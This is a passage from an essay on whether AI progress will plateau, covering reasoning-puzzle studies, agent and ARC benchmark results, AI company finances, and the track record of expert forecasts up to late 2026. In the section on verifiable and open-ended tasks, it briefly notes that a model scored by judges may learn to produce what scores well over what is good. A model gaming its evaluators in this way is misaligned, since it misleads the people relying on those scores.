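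Apple's researchers revised the paper, dropping the impossible river-crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that with ten disks the first mistake usually came within about 100 moves, well before the models ran out of room to answer. They rejected the use of programs, comparing it to a student using software to do the integrals in a mathematics exam. Excluding programs is reasonable when judging what a network can do unaided, but a forecast of what AI systems will be able to do has to take tools into account.

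Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the tests with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. On the Tower of Hanoi, they asked for only a few moves at a time so that length was not a problem, and the model still struggled at around eight disks. Two copies of the model taking turns did worse and often got stuck in loops. On river-crossing puzzles that could be solved, the model managed 100 pairs with a boat for four. The hardest cases were four and five pairs with a boat for three, where very few sequences of moves work. Apple was therefore right that something besides answer length was causing failures on the Tower of Hanoi, but it should not have judged the crossing puzzle's difficulty by its size.

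The clearest answer to the compounding of errors came that November. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, solved the Tower of Hanoi with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without a single mistake. They gave each move to a fresh call of a fairly small model that received only what it needed for that step. The system kept asking until one answer was *k* votes ahead of any other. If each vote is right with probability *p* and there is one rival answer, the right answer wins with probability

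p^k / (p^k + (1 − p)^k)

At 99 per cent accuracy, a single vote per move gives no realistic chance of finishing. Requiring a lead of three votes gives about a 34 per cent chance of a perfect run, and a lead of four raises it to 99 per cent. The chance of a perfect run falls exponentially with the number of moves, but a little more checking can offset this because the error per move shrinks exponentially as the lead, *k*, grows. The calculation assumes that the votes are independent, so the system discarded badly formatted or overlong answers, which tended to indicate errors shared across votes.

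This tested the ability to carry out a plan that the designers had already divided into steps, and most real work does not come that way. *LEAD* (2026) still used the Tower of Hanoi and Checker Jumping to study why models fail to recover from mistakes. Apple's study had found a real weakness in the models of early 2025, which could not reliably follow a known procedure for a few hundred steps. Its evidence for a fundamental barrier was much weaker, because it came from a handful of models from one generation.

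### Agents and the ARC tests

During 2026, reasoning models came to be used mainly as agents, which work through long tasks with tools such as a web browser or a programming environment. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (2026), the engineer Jarred Sumner described supervising Claude to convert a program of about 535,000 lines from one language to another in 11 days. If each line had carried a 0.1 per cent risk of a permanent error, the chance of success would have been about 1 in 10^232. But compilers and tests expose mistakes, and an agent can read the error message and try again.

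Agents still failed often. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that in October its agents completed, without help, 46 per cent of the research tasks they were given that would take a person two to four hours, compared with 23 per cent in March.

The sharpest test of the plateau claims comes from Chollet, whose doubts Marcus had quoted in 2018. He designed the ARC tests to measure how well a system handles unfamiliar problems, so that memorised knowledge would help little. Each ARC-AGI-2 puzzle has a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-3 consists of small games without instructions, in which the player must discover the rules and the goal.

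| Test | Early score | November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | under 1% (best models, March 2026) | 70.3% (GPT-6.2 Astra), 79% (Claude Fable 5.2) |

ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, also verified a score of 100 per cent for GPT-6.2 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models. The 30-point difference shows how much the software around a model can affect its score. Companies also prepare for well-known tests, so a score may overstate how well a model handles unfamiliar problems elsewhere. Even with a generous allowance for that, a rise from under 1 per cent to over 70 per cent in eight months is inconsistent with a plateau.

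### Was scaling enough?

Critics of "scaling alone" can fairly reply that the 2026 models behind these results also depended on reasoning training, tools, checkers and long-running agents. Some of these additions resemble what the critics had asked for. Marcus wanted neural networks combined with symbolic programs. A language model that writes code, runs it and reads the result is such a combination, and so is one that uses Lean to check its proofs. LeCun wanted systems that use more computation on harder problems.

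The reply is weaker on what the new methods were. Marcus expected much of the reasoning itself to be symbolic, but the symbolic parts are mostly ordinary programs that the network writes or calls, and the network decides what to try. LeCun proposed a system that would plan its answer in an abstract form, then generate words one at a time only to express the finished plan. The successful systems instead worked out their answers in the words they generated.

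Scale also continued to matter. In the running-total experiment, larger models lasted many more turns than smaller ones that were equally good at a single step. GPT-4.5, which had no reasoning training, was much better at mathematics than GPT-4o. Reasoning training also takes a lot of computation and works better on a strong pre-trained model. The critics were right that one recipe would run into diminishing returns, as the 2020 formula had implied, but they wrongly expected the field to be stuck with it. Researchers changed the recipe in about two years without giving up neural networks.

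### What today's sceptics say

The most careful sceptics of late 2026 do not predict a plateau. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan expect capabilities to keep improving quickly. They argue that the speed of human and organisational change will determine how quickly AI has effects, and they see a "growing chasm" between tasks with verifiable results and open-ended tasks.

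There is a good technical reason to expect such a gap, because training a model to reason requires a signal that its answer was right. A computer can supply that signal for a proof, a program or a puzzle, but nobody can quickly check whether a business strategy was wise or a historical interpretation fair. Human or AI judges can score such work, but the model may then learn to produce what scores well instead of what is good. Taking the most common of several answers also helps less, because two good essays are almost never identical.

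The gap exists because training works best on tasks with checkable answers, and it is hard to measure because most benchmarks need such answers too. The best-documented progress, including the ARC scores and the mathematical proofs of 2026, therefore comes from these tasks. It is unclear how far skills learned on them carry over to other work. Software offers some grounds for optimism, because agents got better at large projects in which tests cover only part of what makes the result good. However, the companies have also concentrated their efforts on software.

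LeCun's remaining argument is that most knowledge of how physical objects behave is never written down. In his Harvard lecture he calculated that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and has taken in about 10^15 bytes through the eyes, some 50 times as much data as the text used to train a large language model at the time. Counting bytes exaggerates the difference, because successive moments of vision are nearly identical while text is already condensed. But success at proofs and programs does not refute his argument, since neither requires a machine to handle physical objects. LeCun left Meta in late 2025 to found a company that builds models of the physical world. Unlike Frank Rosenblatt, who could not raise the money for his larger machines, the dissenters of the 2020s have been able to test their ideas.

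### A plateau or a crash

A financial collapse would not show that the technology had stopped improving. The market for expert systems collapsed while DEC's XCON was still configuring computers, and LISP machines failed because cheaper computers did the same job. AI companies today could likewise go bankrupt with excellent models if they had paid too much for computers, or if competitors forced prices down. Models could also stop improving and still earn money for decades, as relational databases have.

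The figures for 2026 show rapid growth and very large bets. According to a securities filing that Fortune reported in November, Anthropic's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. Growth over the previous quarter was 47 per cent, after 144 per cent the quarter before. Anthropic made an operating loss of $567 million, which it blamed mainly on expensive short-term computing contracts. (Its net loss was $23.3 billion, but most of that was an accounting charge on convertible notes.)

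Anthropic had also committed to spending about $895 billion, mostly on computing and infrastructure. That is 13 years of revenue at the third quarter's rate, but it would be less than three years of revenue if revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter for another year. Whether the commitments are prudent depends almost entirely on growth that nobody can know in advance. A modest slowdown in sales could do serious damage even if the models kept getting better.

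Nvidia, which makes most of the chips, reported quarterly revenue of $115.8 billion that November, double that of a year earlier, and a profit of $65.3 billion. Nvidia's revenue is its customers' spending, so it shows how much they are investing. It is weak evidence of how much they will earn, though commentators often cite such results as proof that the boom is sound. Makers of LISP machines also had good years while their customers were still hopeful.

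The financial risk affects the technical one more than the reverse. Progress since 2012 has relied on a steep rise in computing power, and investors will fund the next increase only if they remain confident. A crash could therefore slow research for several years, and the slowdown would look very much like the technical limit that critics had predicted.

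## The record of forecasts of imminent breakthroughs

Broken promises about AI made many arguments about its limits easier to believe. James Lighthill, for example, cited letters from scientists who expected human-scale machine intelligence to arrive in the 1980s. But famous promises are a poor sample of what experts expected, because people mostly repeat the boldest and most mistaken ones. Surveys and forecasting tournaments are less selective, and they include forecasts that were far too optimistic and others that were far too pessimistic.

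### Simon and Minsky

On 14 November 1957, Herbert Simon gave a banquet speech to operations researchers in Pittsburgh. He had written it with Allen Newell, and it appeared in print as *Heuristic Problem Solving* (Simon and Newell, 1958). Conversable Economist's *1957* (2020) reprints its four predictions, all for the next ten years:

- "A digital computer will be the world's chess champion", unless the rules barred it from competing. Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, 30 years late.
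- A computer would discover and prove an important new theorem. The first strong candidate was EQP's result on Boolean algebra in 1996.
- A computer would write music that critics accepted as having considerable aesthetic value. This is hard to score, because critics never agreed about computer music.
- Most theories in psychology would take the form of computer programs, or of qualitative statements about them. They did not, although psychologists borrowed many ideas from computing.

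In 1960 Simon went further. Thomas Haigh, writing in Communications of the ACM, quotes him as expecting machines to be technically capable of "any and all human functions in organizations" in "much less than 25 years". By 1985 this forecast had plainly failed, and AI agents still fail at a good deal of office work. Simon also thought that scientists and executives would become a smaller part of the workforce, and "mahouts [elephant drivers] and wheelbarrow pushers" a larger one. This prediction looks less strange now that AI has proved the Riemann hypothesis while most manual work still needs people.

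Marvin Minsky wrote in 1967 that the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved" within a generation. AGIRecord, a website that collects failed predictions, counts a generation as 30 years and lists the prediction as wrong as of 1997. In a magazine article about SRI's robot Shakey, Darrach (1970) quoted Minsky as expecting "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years. Minsky later said that Darrach had misquoted him, but the quote became one of the most repeated predictions in the history of AI.

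Muehlhauser (2016) studied old forecasts to test the common assumption that AI has been repeatedly over-hyped. He concluded that the hype peaked between 1956 and about 1973, and that later accounts tend to exaggerate how much there was even then.

### Radiologists and driverless cars

In November 2016 Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that "people should stop training radiologists now". He called it completely obvious that deep learning would do better than radiologists within five years, then added that it might take ten. Both periods have now passed.

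Hinton was partly right about the software. In a Swedish trial of more than 100,000 women, AI-supported breast screening found 29 per cent more cancers than standard screening, and radiologists had 44 per cent fewer scans to read. But his advice about training was bad. The New York Times reported in 2025 that the Mayo Clinic had more than 400 radiologists, 55 per cent more than in 2016. Reading images is only part of their work, and hospitals order more scans as scanning gets easier. Hinton told the newspaper that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only the analysis of images.

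Forecasts about driverless cars were also too optimistic. In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would be able to use them within five years. Google's project, by then a separate company called Waymo, opened a driverless service to the public in October 2020, in part of the Phoenix area. In 2016 Ford promised a car without a steering wheel for ride-hailing services by 2021, but its partner on the project closed in 2022. Elon Musk said in April 2019 that Tesla would have "over a million robotaxis on the road" the next year. Tesla's first robotaxis began service in 2025, with a safety monitor in each car.

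By November 2026 Waymo was giving more than half a million rides a week. Fortune reported that, in Waymo's own analysis of over 270 million driverless miles, the company's cars had 82 per cent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. That month California barred the cars from freeways after several drove into a construction closure, and Waymo paused its freeway rides nationwide. Brin's forecast was about three years too early for one city and much further off for most of the world.

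### What experts said when someone asked them all

At about the time Lighthill was writing, 67 British and American computer scientists answered a poll about when machines would reach human-level intelligence. Donald Michie reported the results in *Machines and the Theory of Intelligence* (Michie, 1973). Their estimates were split roughly equally between 20 years, 50 years and more than 50 years, according to *Michie Survey*, a page by AI Impacts, a research group that studies AI forecasts.

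The middle answer was therefore 2022, so the typical respondent did not expect an imminent breakthrough. The one-third of respondents who chose 20 years were wrong, but Lighthill's correspondents were clearly more hopeful than the typical expert. The poll was crude. It apparently offered only five answers, so someone who expected 35 years may have rounded up. Even so, AI Impacts' *Michie and overoptimism* points out that a well-known collection of AI predictions contains only eleven others from before 1980. If the individual predictions disagree with the poll, they are more likely to be the outliers.

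In 2012, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala analysed a collection of 257 public statements about AI gathered by the Singularity Institute, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Of these, 95 gave a date for human-level AI. Armstrong and Sotala reduced each of those forecasts to a single year and compared groups of forecasters. More than a third of the dates were 15 to 25 years after the statement. Experts' dates looked much like those of non-experts and those of earlier forecasts that had already failed.

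The method can't show that experts know nothing about the question, though the result is often taken to mean that. People with striking views make more public statements, and whoever compiles the forecasts has to convert vague statements into specific years. The comparison with failed forecasts is also biased toward short ones, because a forecast made in 1970 could have failed by 2012 only if its date was less than 42 years ahead. Katja Grace of AI Impacts later found an error in the analysis.

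*Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016) reported a median forecast of an even chance of high-level machine intelligence around 2040–2050. The choice of respondents affected this result, because they ranged from the most cited AI researchers to people at conferences on AGI, and the AGI groups gave the earliest dates (*Forecasting Transformative AI*, 2019).

AI Impacts reduced this problem by writing to everyone who had published at major machine-learning conferences. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that 352 researchers, 21 per cent of those contacted, replied to the first survey in 2016. They estimated when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. Their combined forecast gave an even chance of this by 2061. The date was 2060 in the 2022 survey and 2047 in the 2023 survey.

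An earlier date was reasonable because ChatGPT and GPT-4 had appeared between the last two surveys. But Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, also asked about 32 specific tasks from the previous survey. Those dates moved earlier by only one year on average, and 11 of them moved later. The general date moved by 13 years, which should not have happened if the researchers had derived it from their views about particular abilities, since those views barely changed. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports that researchers who answered in both 2016 and 2019 also changed their forecast, from 2062 to 2076, though the group was small enough for this to be chance.

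The wording of the question mattered more than the year of the survey. Some of the 2023 respondents were asked about "occupations" instead of "tasks", and they gave an even chance by 2116, about 70 years after the 2047 date for tasks. This gap makes little sense, since a machine that can do every task in a job can do the job. The format of the question also mattered. Researchers who were given a probability and asked for a year put the even chance 17 years away, while those who were given years and asked for probabilities put it 34 years away. Grace and colleagues don't know which format is more accurate, so they average the two, and the 2047 date depends partly on that choice.

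Forecasts of rare events can be even more sensitive to the format of the answer. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute’s* (2025) cites a survey in which the median chance of human extinction by 2100 was 5 per cent when people answered in percentages. When they answered in the form "1 in X", the median was about 1 in 15 million, which is 750,000 times smaller.

### Forecasts that were too slow

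Tournaments ask narrower questions that somebody can later score. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 169 people, some of them experts in a relevant field and others "superforecasters", who had been among the most accurate in earlier tournaments. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to what AI systems went on to achieve:

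| Result | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score on MMLU, multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

All four results depended on how fast language models improved, so the forecasters' one large mistake about that pace affected all four forecasts. If the results had been independent, the superforecasters' figures would have implied a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' figures about 1 in 500.

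Individual forecasters also failed to beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The rule had an advantage because many of the tournament's 38 resolved questions were about things that change slowly. But the result is still a useful warning to anyone who expects a trend to stop without a definite reason.

People who followed AI closely did better over a single year. At the turn of 2025, 421 people answered a survey about how the year would end. Most of those with experience in AI had five years of it or less, and half of all respondents expected human-level AI by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* compares their median forecasts with the results:

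| Question | Starting point | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, very hard mathematics | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| SWE-bench Verified, software repairs | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| OSWorld, using a computer | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench, security contests | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | about 0.4% | 2% | about 0.6% |

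The accuracy of the FrontierMath forecasts is a little less impressive than it looks, because OpenAI's o3 raised the best score to 24 per cent while the survey was open. Respondents who expected human-level AI soon forecast higher scores than the others, but they were no more accurate overall. Accurately forecasting next year's benchmark scores is therefore weak evidence that someone's date for AGI is right.

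Broader expert panels still underestimated the pace of AI progress in 2025 and 2026. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys more than 300 specialists, and the median participant spends 44 minutes on each round, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). In one round, the median expert predicted that the best score on a hard programming test would be 14 per cent in 2026 and 33 per cent by the end of 2030. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports that GPT-5.2 reached 33 per cent on one set of the questions soon after the round closed. In April and May 2026, the panel's median forecast was that, by the end of the year, AI would complete software tasks of up to 3.4 hours 80 per cent of the time. METR measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model before that round closed, according to the institute's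 *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

The largest misses were in mathematics. In 2023 the researchers surveyed by Grace and colleagues expected AI to take 27 years to solve a long-standing problem such as one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for solving each of these, and its president said in June 2025 that "we're very far away from AI being able to say anything serious" about them. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025), a report from the same expert panel, gives a median forecast of a 10 per cent chance that AI would solve one or substantially help to solve one by 2027, and a 20 per cent chance by 2030.

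OpenAI released a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about the equations of fluid flow, in September 2026. An AI proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. A few days earlier, the forecasting site Metaculus had a central estimate of 2035 for a proof. Häggström (2026), in *Has the Riemann hypothesis fallen?*, recalls that the mathematician Terence Tao had suggested 2050 just a month before. The night before the announcement, someone at dinner asked the computer scientist Scott Aaronson whether an AI proof was still several years away. In *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*, Aaronson (2026) says he advised against being sure of such things any more.

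Some of these forecasts were better than they look. The panel's question requires the Clay Institute to recognise the solution, which it will not do until at least two years after publication. In Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland says he gave only 2 per cent for 2027, against 40 per cent for 2030, because of this rule. He had taken Demis Hassabis, the founder of DeepMind, seriously when Hassabis said in January 2025 that DeepMind was close to solving one of the problems and might do so within a year and a half. OpenAI solved one first, about two months after that period ended. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, notes that many Metaculus users leave old forecasts in place, so the true expectation there was probably somewhat earlier than 2035.

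### Tests, products and general ability

People have tended to underestimate how soon AI would pass a well-defined test, and to overestimate how soon it would replace workers, spread through the physical world or match people in general. The scorecard in Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* includes both kinds of error from one survey. Researchers had expected AI to write simple sorting programs in Python by 2026, and it did so in 2021. They had also expected a robot to fold laundry as well as the best humans by about 2021, which had not happened when the article appeared in 2023. Open Philanthropy likewise found that forecasters in an earlier Metaculus tournament with cash prizes had underestimated progress on benchmarks.

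Part of the reason is that some tasks need much more reliability than others. A program that answers 90 per cent of the questions on a test has done well, but a car that drives 99.9 per cent of its miles without a mistake makes about 13 mistakes a year over a typical American driver's mileage. A company also has to manufacture its product and satisfy regulators and customers. Other technologies face similar delays. The experts in the 2022 tournament expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50.

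Forecasts about driverless taxis can soon be tested too. Driverless taxis made 0.27 per cent of American ride-hailing trips in late 2024, when Waymo was giving roughly 150,000 rides a week. If the market has stayed the same size, half a million rides a week would be a little under 1 per cent. The expert panel's median forecast for 2027 was 7.3 per cent. Mayland gave more weight to regulation and manufacturing and forecast 2.2 per cent, which currently looks much closer.

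Revenue is an exception to this pattern, as the three companies' sales grew almost fivefold in 2025, faster than even very optimistic forecasters had expected. Software that people can use through a website spreads without new factories or city-by-city permits, so its use may grow at a pace closer to that of benchmark scores than that of driverless cars.

General ability is hard to forecast for a different reason. People choose a difficult task as a sign of it, and then a machine does that task without having general ability. Simon and Newell thought a successful chess machine would have penetrated to the core of human intellectual effort, but Deep Blue could only play chess. The MIT mathematician Andrew Sutherland made the same kind of inference in 2024, when he said that if an AI proved the Riemann hypothesis, "mathematicians having jobs will be the least of our problems". It is too early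 to tell whether he is right, and the models of 2026 are far more general than Deep Blue.

### Forecasts open in December 2026

Open Philanthropy's *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?* looked for a track record of long-range forecasts and found that they are often too vague to judge. Several current forecasts are specific enough to be worth recording.

Digg reported on 25 November that Shane Legg, another of DeepMind's founders, put the chance of "Minimal AGI" before 2028 at over 50 per cent, and provisionally at 65 per cent. He means an AI that can do the cognitive tasks people can typically do. He has given dates close to 2028 since at least 2011. A single outcome can't prove a 65 per cent forecast wrong, but the Brier score measures how far the forecast was from the outcome. It is (p − o)², where p is the probability and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores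 are better. If Minimal AGI arrives before 2028, Legg scores 0.12 and somebody who said 10 per cent scores 0.81. If it doesn't, Legg scores 0.42 and the sceptic 0.01.

The Free Press Journal reported in October that Hassabis expected AGI within two to three years, between autumn 2028 and autumn 2029. He counts a system as AGI only if it has the full range of human cognitive abilities. He has also proposed testing whether a system trained only on what people knew in 1911 could derive general relativity, as Einstein did by 1915. The test is specific, but there may not be enough text from before 1911 to train a strong model, so a failure would be hard to interpret.

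The expert panel is far more cautious. Its definition of AGI requires a system to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 per cent of their useful tasks, for no more than five times the cost of their labour. In spring 2026 the median expert gave an 80 per cent chance that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system exists, with an expected date of 2050 if that happens. The panel's definition is stricter than Legg's, which explains some of the gap of more than 20 years between the two forecasts, but probably not most of it. A question from the 2022 tournament, on whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, will resolve sooner. Superforecasters gave this a 1 per cent chance and experts gave it 9 per cent.

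OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028. In September 2026 it announced that it had met its earlier goal of an automated "research intern", but OpenAI both set that goal and judged the result. A fair check in 2028 would measure how often its agents can, without help, complete projects that would take a person weeks or months. It would also test them on choosing which projects to pursue.

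Complexity theorists disagree about how soon someone will resolve P versus NP, the most famous open problem in their field. Aaronson wrote on 25 November that he now felt "a proof of P ≠ NP is not far". Lance Fortnow, who also believes that P and NP differ, sees no good approach. In December he repeated an old prediction, "I won't see a proof in my lifetime by man or machine". Aaronson gave no date, but a proof in the next few decades would refute Fortnow. In the week after the Riemann proof, the odds on a prediction market that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5 per cent to over 50. Mowshowitz thinks the first figure was too low and the second an overreaction.
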